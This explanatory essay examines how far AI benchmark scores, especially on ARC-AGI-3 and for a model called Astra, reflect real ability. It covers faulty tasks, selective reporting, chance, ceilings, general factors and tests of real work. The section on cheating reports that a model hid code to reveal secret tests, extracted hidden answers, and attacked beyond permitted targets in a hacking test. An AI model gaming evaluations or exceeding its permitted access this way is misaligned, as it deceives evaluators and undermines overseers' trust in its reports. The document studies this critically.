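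Designers could do something similar with the games by adding a level on which a likely shortcut fails. Suppose the switch that opens a door on every earlier level is both the nearest one and the one with the same shape as the door. On the new level, a switch with a different shape would be nearer than the matching one. A player who had learned to match the shapes would go straight to the correct switch, while a player who had learned to use the nearest switch would waste moves. People who had never played the game would provide the human baseline for the new level.

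## What else makes a reported score misleading?

The experiments with altered puzzles work only if the test marks correct answers as correct. In 2026, audits of three leading benchmarks found hundreds of tasks on which a correct answer could be marked wrong.

### Tasks with mistakes in them

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, a model is given a description of a problem in real software and must change the code to solve it. Hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review missed many of them. Reviewers re-examined 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

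The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the task description left out. In one task, the hidden tests load a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail.

The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks, though The Decoder applied it to the whole benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that appeared to fail about a fifth of the tasks may have failed very few fair ones.

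Faulty tasks can also push scores up when their hidden tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI found such tasks, along with more hidden tests that were too strict, when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

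Frontier models had already scored 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and every broken task led to failure, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed many broken tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark or more. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from models that had seen the original solution in training, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in the older benchmark that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Models also copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

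In mathematics benchmarks, errors in the official answers mostly lower scores. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. A model submits an answer, often a whole number, and software compares it with the official one. If the official answer is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and an incorrect one is unlikely to match it by luck.

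Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 for the new version, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores then rose "across the board" while the ranking of the models stayed similar, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. A flawed test can thus rank models fairly well and still misstate their level, which is what a claim of human parity depends on.

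### Models that cheat

A model can also get round a sound task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

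Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some of its intermediate submissions, it hid code that would reveal the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
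|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate.

None of the three treatments shows whether Sol could have done the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol couldn't, and counting it as success assumes Sol could. The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions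 as a result.

Astra may be less likely to cheat. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything beyond the permitted target. Without the commercial product's safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But the test is OpenAI's own, and hacking tasks present different opportunities to cheat than puzzle games do.

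### The figures that changed after Astra's launch

Companies also choose which results to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours. The table adds values from a later copy of the page. The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model, and the ExploitBench figure is for a version of that hacking test that uses recently discovered software flaws.

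| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–Aug 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

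Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that this is very quick to do and "better for their marketing". They also complained that the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

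OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had changed the figures to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the late changes, because all of these usually keep changing in the days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

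The changes are weak evidence for the charge, because a company looking for flattering numbers would be unlikely to stop at the ones that remain. TNW wrote that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI, which fairly describes the first evening, but OpenAI later reversed the largest ones. Of the changes to the published page that Forlini lists, three survive in the later copy. Astra gained 0.2 points on a coding test, and two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health test.

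OpenAI's explanations are less reassuring because they conflict. OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which suggests that 5.5% is the fairer figure. The later copy of OpenAI's page gives 5.5% but attributes it to a limit on the number of turns that real customers wouldn't face, which suggests that 11.5% is fairer.

There is better evidence for a milder version of the charge. According to a note below OpenAI's results tables, the scores are "the maximum at any effort". In the draft that journalists received before the launch, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at the "max" effort setting. The published figure was 99.9%, the result at the "high" setting and the best of the six. (Forlini gives it as 99.99%, probably by mistake.) OpenAI disclosed this rule, so it isn't deception, but the rule always produces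 the most favourable figure.

In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results for its Llama 4 model from an internal version that customers couldn't get. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### How much can chance change a score?

OpenAI's appeal to random variation is easy to check with a little arithmetic. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and success on one task doesn't affect the others. It will solve 40 on average, but the number will differ from run to run, with a standard deviation of

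$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 2.8 \text{ tasks},$$

or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of scores should fall within two standard deviations of the average, which here means between roughly 69% and 91%. With 500 tasks, the range would shrink to about 76% to 84%.

Many prominent tests are this small. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, has 43 problems, two of them public. The published percentages are consistent with scoring only the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% means it solved 32 problems instead of 36. Chance could produce a drop of that size, though it is larger than the "few percentage points" OpenAI mentioned. The ExploitBench version in the table has only 20 tasks, and Sol's two scores differ by about one task.

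Chance affects a reported score in two ways. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the test's designers may happen to have picked tasks that suit the model. Averaging the results of many runs reduces the first effect, but only adding more tasks can reduce the second.

Running a benchmark repeatedly makes the score more misleading if a company reports the best run instead of the average. For the model above, whose true success rate is 80%, the expected best score rises with the number of runs as follows.

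| Number of runs | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% |
| 5 | 86.4% |
| 10 | 88.3% |
| 20 | 89.9% |

The model's score rises by almost ten points without the model getting any better. These figures are close to a worst case, because real models tend to fail the same tasks each time. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 96% within four. When Sol failed a task once, it usually failed it on all four attempts.

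Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can raise a score more than reporting the best complete run. This method raised Astra's score on SRE-Bench from 88.0% to 99.2%. OpenAI published and labelled both figures, which gives readers what they need. The score is misleading when a company gives only the higher figure and doesn't mention the number of attempts.

### Scores near the ceiling

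A score is also misleading when a model solves nearly everything in the test. Just as a bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms shows 120 for everyone who is heavier, the test gives the same score to a model that barely manages the hardest task and one that could do tasks ten times harder.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an estimate of how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The usual method is to plot a model's success rate against the time people need for each task, fit an S-shaped curve, and find where it crosses 50%. This works if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5, so too little of the curve's downward part was left to fit. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer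 tasks, and the result was between eight minutes and an hour.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model always succeeds on tasks like those in the test. A model that succeeds on 94% of such tasks would get a perfect score on about one in 22 tests of 50 tasks each.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be below 100%. OpenAI warns in a footnote that some flaws included in the new ExploitBench may be impossible to exploit in the required way, so Astra's 39.0% may be closer to the maximum than it seems.

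Test designers can avoid a ceiling on scores by using unsolved problems, whose difficulty nobody knows. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which left little room for higher scores, but Epoch AI also tests models on open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each question, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Such a test has no human baseline, though, because nobody had solved the problems when it began.

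### How common are these faults, and does ARC-AGI-3 have them?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading academic conferences. Almost all had at least one weakness in what they set out to measure, how they measured it, or what they concluded. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 32.4% included a comparison with people. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

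These percentages are approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The review stops at 2024, and it covers how researchers designed and described their benchmarks, so it doesn't show how far off any particular score is. But the missing error estimates are a serious problem in themselves, because margins of error are wide on a small test.

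ARC-AGI-3 does better than most of these benchmarks. ARC Prize defines the ability it wants to measure, though its definition of intelligence is contested. People have finished every game, so none is impossible, unlike some of the programming tasks. The game itself registers when a player completes a level, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. A programming error could still create a shortcut that human testers never noticed, like the fault Liew claims to have found in 18 of the public games.

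Sol's kind of cheating is also harder in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, where the harness gives the model no tools, only a picture and a choice of moves. In a programming test, a model can open files and run code, so it can search for the answers.

ARC Prize runs the official tests and published all 12 of Astra's results, which protects readers against selective reporting. The six scores with the Provider Adapter average 98.3%, so picking the best, 99.9%, added only 1.6 points. But a company can still quote the best figures from different runs. OpenAI's announcement quotes the 99.9% score and Kamradt's statement that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, though the 96% figure comes from the run that scored 98.6%. TNW also noticed that a post by Chollet gave Astra's score with the Standard harness as 66%, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

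Chance also affects scores on this test, because it has only 55 semi-private games and each setting was run once. As an estimate of how Astra would do on other games of the same kind, the 62.7% has a margin of error of at most about 13 points either way. That figure treats every game as all or nothing, and partial credit makes the true margin smaller. Chance hardly matters for the six scores with the Provider Adapter, since they all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%.

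Those six scores are too close to the maximum to show how much harder a game Astra could learn. The separate action counts help only a little because they come from the same games. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score in September was 37 points below the maximum, so better models could still score higher.

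## Do high scores go with ability on other tests and in real work?

Even a test without faults may measure only a narrow skill. Psychologists take human intelligence tests seriously partly because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and at school and work. If ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect a general ability to learn, models with high scores should do well on unrelated tests and in jobs that require learning something new.

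### How many scores become one factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. He proposed a single cause for this, "general intelligence", which psychologists abbreviate to g. An invented example with four AI models illustrates the statistics.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
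| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

A model that does well on one of the three tests, in mathematics, coding and law, usually does well on the other two. The correlation between scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, is 0.85 for mathematics and coding, 0.80 for mathematics and law, and 0.42 for coding and law.

Principal component analysis puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, a standard measure of how much the models' scores differ. In this example, that sum captures 80% of the variance. If the three tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only a third. When every test counts positively towards the sum, researchers call it a general factor.

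### General factors in language models

Language models tend to have a stronger general factor than people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models, mostly small open ones, on 12 tests that ranged from arithmetic to European history. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

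Later studies also find the factor but differ on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a more varied set of tests that includes video and computer use. One factor tends to account for more of the variance when the tests are fewer and more alike.

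Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces the effect of chance on its score and so raises correlations. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.63 across the six tests with at most 52 questions. None of their tests measured spatial ability, which is one reason they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

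Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, since psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. An analysis can't detect an ability that none of its tests requires.

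Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure is based on only four models, too few to confirm a change. With four models, the factor's share would be at least a third whatever their scores were.

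### Why a shared factor need not be a single ability

A company with more money, data and computing power can make a model better at mathematics, coding and law, even if progress in one does nothing for the others. Similarly, countries with good hospitals tend to have good railways because rich countries can afford both. A statistician who compared countries would find a strong general factor of "infrastructure", even though building a railway doesn't cure patients.

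Researchers have tried to remove two of these shared causes, size and release date. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between open models' results on 19 mostly reasoning-based tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after subtracting the effect of size. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. I think this goes a little too far, because size explained only about 47% of the variation in that factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still as high as the average for people.

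Newer models also do better on almost everything. When Krakauer subtracted each test's trend over time, the share of variance explained by the general factor fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that almost any two tests will correlate if their results include both very old and very new models, because the new models beat the old ones on both.

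Much of the general factor therefore remains after both corrections. It could still come from overlapping training data or companies' spending, which neither correction removes. Krakauer notes that even in people, psychologists disagree on whether g is a real capacity of the brain or only a useful summary of test scores.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

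Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the part of the scores that the general factor doesn't explain. The second component favours models that are good at acting on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the joking name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

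Epoch AI says a better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for. ARC-AGI-3 came close at launch, and models that were already strong on other tests scored below 1% on it. This result fits the contingent world somewhat better, but a single ability could also have produced it if the games required more of that ability than any model then had.

### How Epoch AI combines the tests

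A plain average of a model's scores would be unfair, because companies rarely run every model on every test. A strong model that took only hard tests could end up below a weak one that took only easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b follows

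$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 3.

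Software then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version uses 41 benchmarks and requires a model to have results on at least four, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These values are arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

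Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but they use one because it is simple and works fairly well. Their capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A combination of many tests can therefore be a better guide to performance on long tasks than most single tests, though METR's tasks are also a test rather than real work.

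A highly specialized model may get a low value on the index despite being excellent in its field. Developers can also raise a model's value by training for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues also found clear exceptions to their predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

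### Astra's place on two indices

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same harness. But its score on the ECI rose at close to the usual pace. Epoch AI gave Astra 167 points in September 2026, 17 more than GPT-5 had in August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured for the best models since September 2024.

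The two results are consistent. In the formula above, going from 7.8% to 62.7% requires the quantity inside σ to grow by about 3. If Sol scored 90% on another test with a third of the slope, the same gain in capability would bring Astra to only 96%. An ordinary improvement can produce a huge jump on a steep test whose difficulty lies just above the old model's capability. But Astra may also have improved at puzzle games in particular, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

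Astra first scored 61 on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. After the firm had revised the index twice, Astra tied for first with Fable 5.1 at 53. Astra was the same model, but its score fell and its rank rose because the firm had changed what went into the index.

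In November 2026, several of the best models tied at 62 on yet another version of the index. Scores from different versions of a composite index aren't directly comparable, so the one-point difference from Astra's 61 doesn't show how far the field had advanced.

A composite score also depends on which tests its makers include. If an index leaves out ARC-AGI-3, progress on that test doesn't affect the score. In a plain average of ten tests including ARC-AGI-3, a 55-point gain on it adds 5.5 points, which small losses on the other tests can cancel. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also dropped in the ranking on GDPval-AA v2, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations.

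Artificial Analysis (2026) found a clear improvement on AA-Briefcase, another of its tests of office work, where Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Two tests of office work by the same firm can therefore give different impressions of a model.

These findings are consistent with OpenAI's claims of gains over Sol, although Live Science presents them as a contradiction. OpenAI reported different tests, and a model can improve on those while its average on others stays flat. Models that tie on the index can also differ in how many tokens they use. Astra matched Fable 5.1 with 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000.

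### Profiles instead of a single number

Other researchers prefer to list a model's strengths and weaknesses separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Gary Marcus, turns the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult into a score. It gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence.

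| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it has learned for later use. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this ability, because a player needs to remember the rules of a game only until the game ends. An AI system that learned a new computer program as quickly as a person but, unlike a person, forgot it by the next day could still get a perfect score on the games.

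The ten separate scores are more informative than their total. A model with full marks for everything except long-term memory, where it scored zero, would get 90. That looks like near-AGI, but the model would do many jobs very badly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, since a single zero makes the whole product zero, and that seems too harsh. The fairest summary is probably somewhere in between, but no calculation can determine how much a missing ability should count.

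*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for saying exactly whom a model has to match, but criticizes it for not stating whether a model must act on its own initiative or only answer prompts. This matters for OpenAI's Charter, which requires high autonomy. The paper judges that the models of 2025 clearly fail the definition, because it requires parity across the whole profile.

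A more radical objection is that human tests don't suit language models at all. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models all got perfect scores on the same 50 knowledge questions, so the test couldn't separate them. It calculates the odds of this happening by chance as about 1 in 10^120. That figure assumes each model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the simpler explanation is that the questions were too easy. The paper also claims as a theorem that a general factor in models has nothing in common with human g, but its formula only lists possible causes.

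*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental faculties. Researchers could then see whether a system is below the human median on some faculties, above it on all ten, or in the 99th percentile on all ten. This would be more precise than "human level", which could refer to any part of the human range. The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical systems. Scores for Astra would be more useful than scores for GPT-5, which is a year older.

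### Research, freelance projects and office software

Brockman connected the "AGI era" with computer use, so tests of that skill are more relevant to his claim than puzzle games are. On one such test, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. This is good progress, particularly in speed, but the gain is much smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3.

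Most tests of this kind still consist of tasks that software can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no answer key. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers, and who knew the problems better than any outside reviewer, then graded the results.

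The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be biased towards their own approach to a problem. Still, the agents' failure fits ARC Prize's view that reasoning models do best where they get exact feedback, since nobody can tell a researcher right after a day's work whether an idea was good.

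The study can't show whether models that score high on ARC-AGI-3 also do good research, because neither model in the study scored high. Repeating the study with Astra would be worthwhile.

Paid work was also hard for the models of 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the kind of projects freelancers do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. In the same month, Hendrycks and colleagues published their profile, in which GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics. The models tested were all older than Astra, so the 2.5% does not measure what Astra could do, but it illustrates how far performance at work can lag behind performance on exams.

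A freelance project also takes many more steps than an exam question. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The model will complete the job about 12% of the time. If it improves to 99% on each step, it will complete the job about 82% of the time. A model can therefore do well on tests of single steps for years while being of little use for whole jobs, then become useful quite suddenly.

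### Everyday tasks

OpenAI has also built a test from tasks that people would like to hand over, such as shopping, budgeting and apartment hunting. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed about 4,000 people. About 100 users then wrote tasks, the personal background a model would need, and the marking criteria. They had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. For example, someone who proposed a financial planning task needed several years' experience of working with an adviser.

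Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Astra got 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% for managing volunteers before a flood, and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. These scores are well above its average, so it must have done considerably worse on other tasks.

This test is closer to ordinary life than a puzzle game, and the improvement is large. However, OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and HeadTopics gives no score for people. The result also can't establish a link with ARC-AGI-3. Both scores rose between GPT-5.2 and Astra, but so did nearly every other score, and two models are too few to separate the possible causes. GPT-5.2 could already do about half of these errands, while a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, so a model can evidently be of some use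 in everyday life without whatever the games measure.

### Signs that the ability carries over

The best evidence that models can do more than pass tests comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's Erdős questions were open, so no model could have found the answers in its training data. People or AI systems have since solved some of them. A new proof is real work that mathematicians can check and use.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check many proofs and give a model exact feedback. Success there shows that models can go beyond known answers, but they may not do as well in a field such as management, where even experts may still disagree years later about whether a decision was right.

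A robotics result hints at wider transfer. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI. Controlling a robot has little in common with writing proofs, so this would be good evidence for Epoch AI's "deep" world if OpenAI didn't train the model specially for robots. Outsiders can't tell whether it did.

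### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100.0% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so with the Provider Adapter, and scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. It did not lead on the composite indices. Mowshowitz reports that it matched Anthropic's Fable on the ECI, and that on Artificial Analysis's index Fable 5.2 was ahead of Astra when run at its most expensive setting and tied with it at the second most expensive.

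Many users were disappointed. Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own writing, design and programming, reported that none of its staff who tried the model went back to it. They found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too soon when building whole programs. Other users praised it for hard problems. One said it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Several recommended it for narrow tasks under the direction of another model.

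Such comments are weak evidence, since people with strong opinions are the most likely to post and many of them were used to a rival model. But Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making the new models pleasant to work with, so the complaints aren't only a matter of taste. Mowshowitz describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

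An AI system could score perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and still be bad at working out what a user wants. The games also require a player to discover an unstated goal, but each game has one fixed goal, and a player who guesses wrong finds out when the level doesn't end. A user may have several conflicting goals, may be unable to put them into words, and may notice a misunderstanding only after the work is done.

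### Comparing models that differ mainly on the games

Chollet wanted to know whether systems with higher scores on his test are more useful in the real world. The studies of work above don't answer this for ARC-AGI-3, because they compare at most a few models and don't separate performance on its games from general progress in AI.

A better comparison would use two models that score similarly on other tests but far apart on the games, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small. Researchers could give both a job that uses unfamiliar in-house software, without a manual, and count their mistakes over the first 50 assignments. If the games measure how fast a model learns, Sonnet's mistakes should start falling much sooner. Both models would need the same memory features, or the researchers would partly be measuring the harness again.

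One pair isn't enough, because the two models differ in many other ways. With 30 models, researchers could use the ECI to predict how well each one learns the job, then check whether adding the ARC-AGI-3 score improves the prediction. Suppose the ECI alone explained 60% of the differences in how well the models learn the job. An employer would learn almost nothing new from the games if adding them raised this to 62%, but a rise to 80% would mean the games measure something that matters at work and that the other tests miss.
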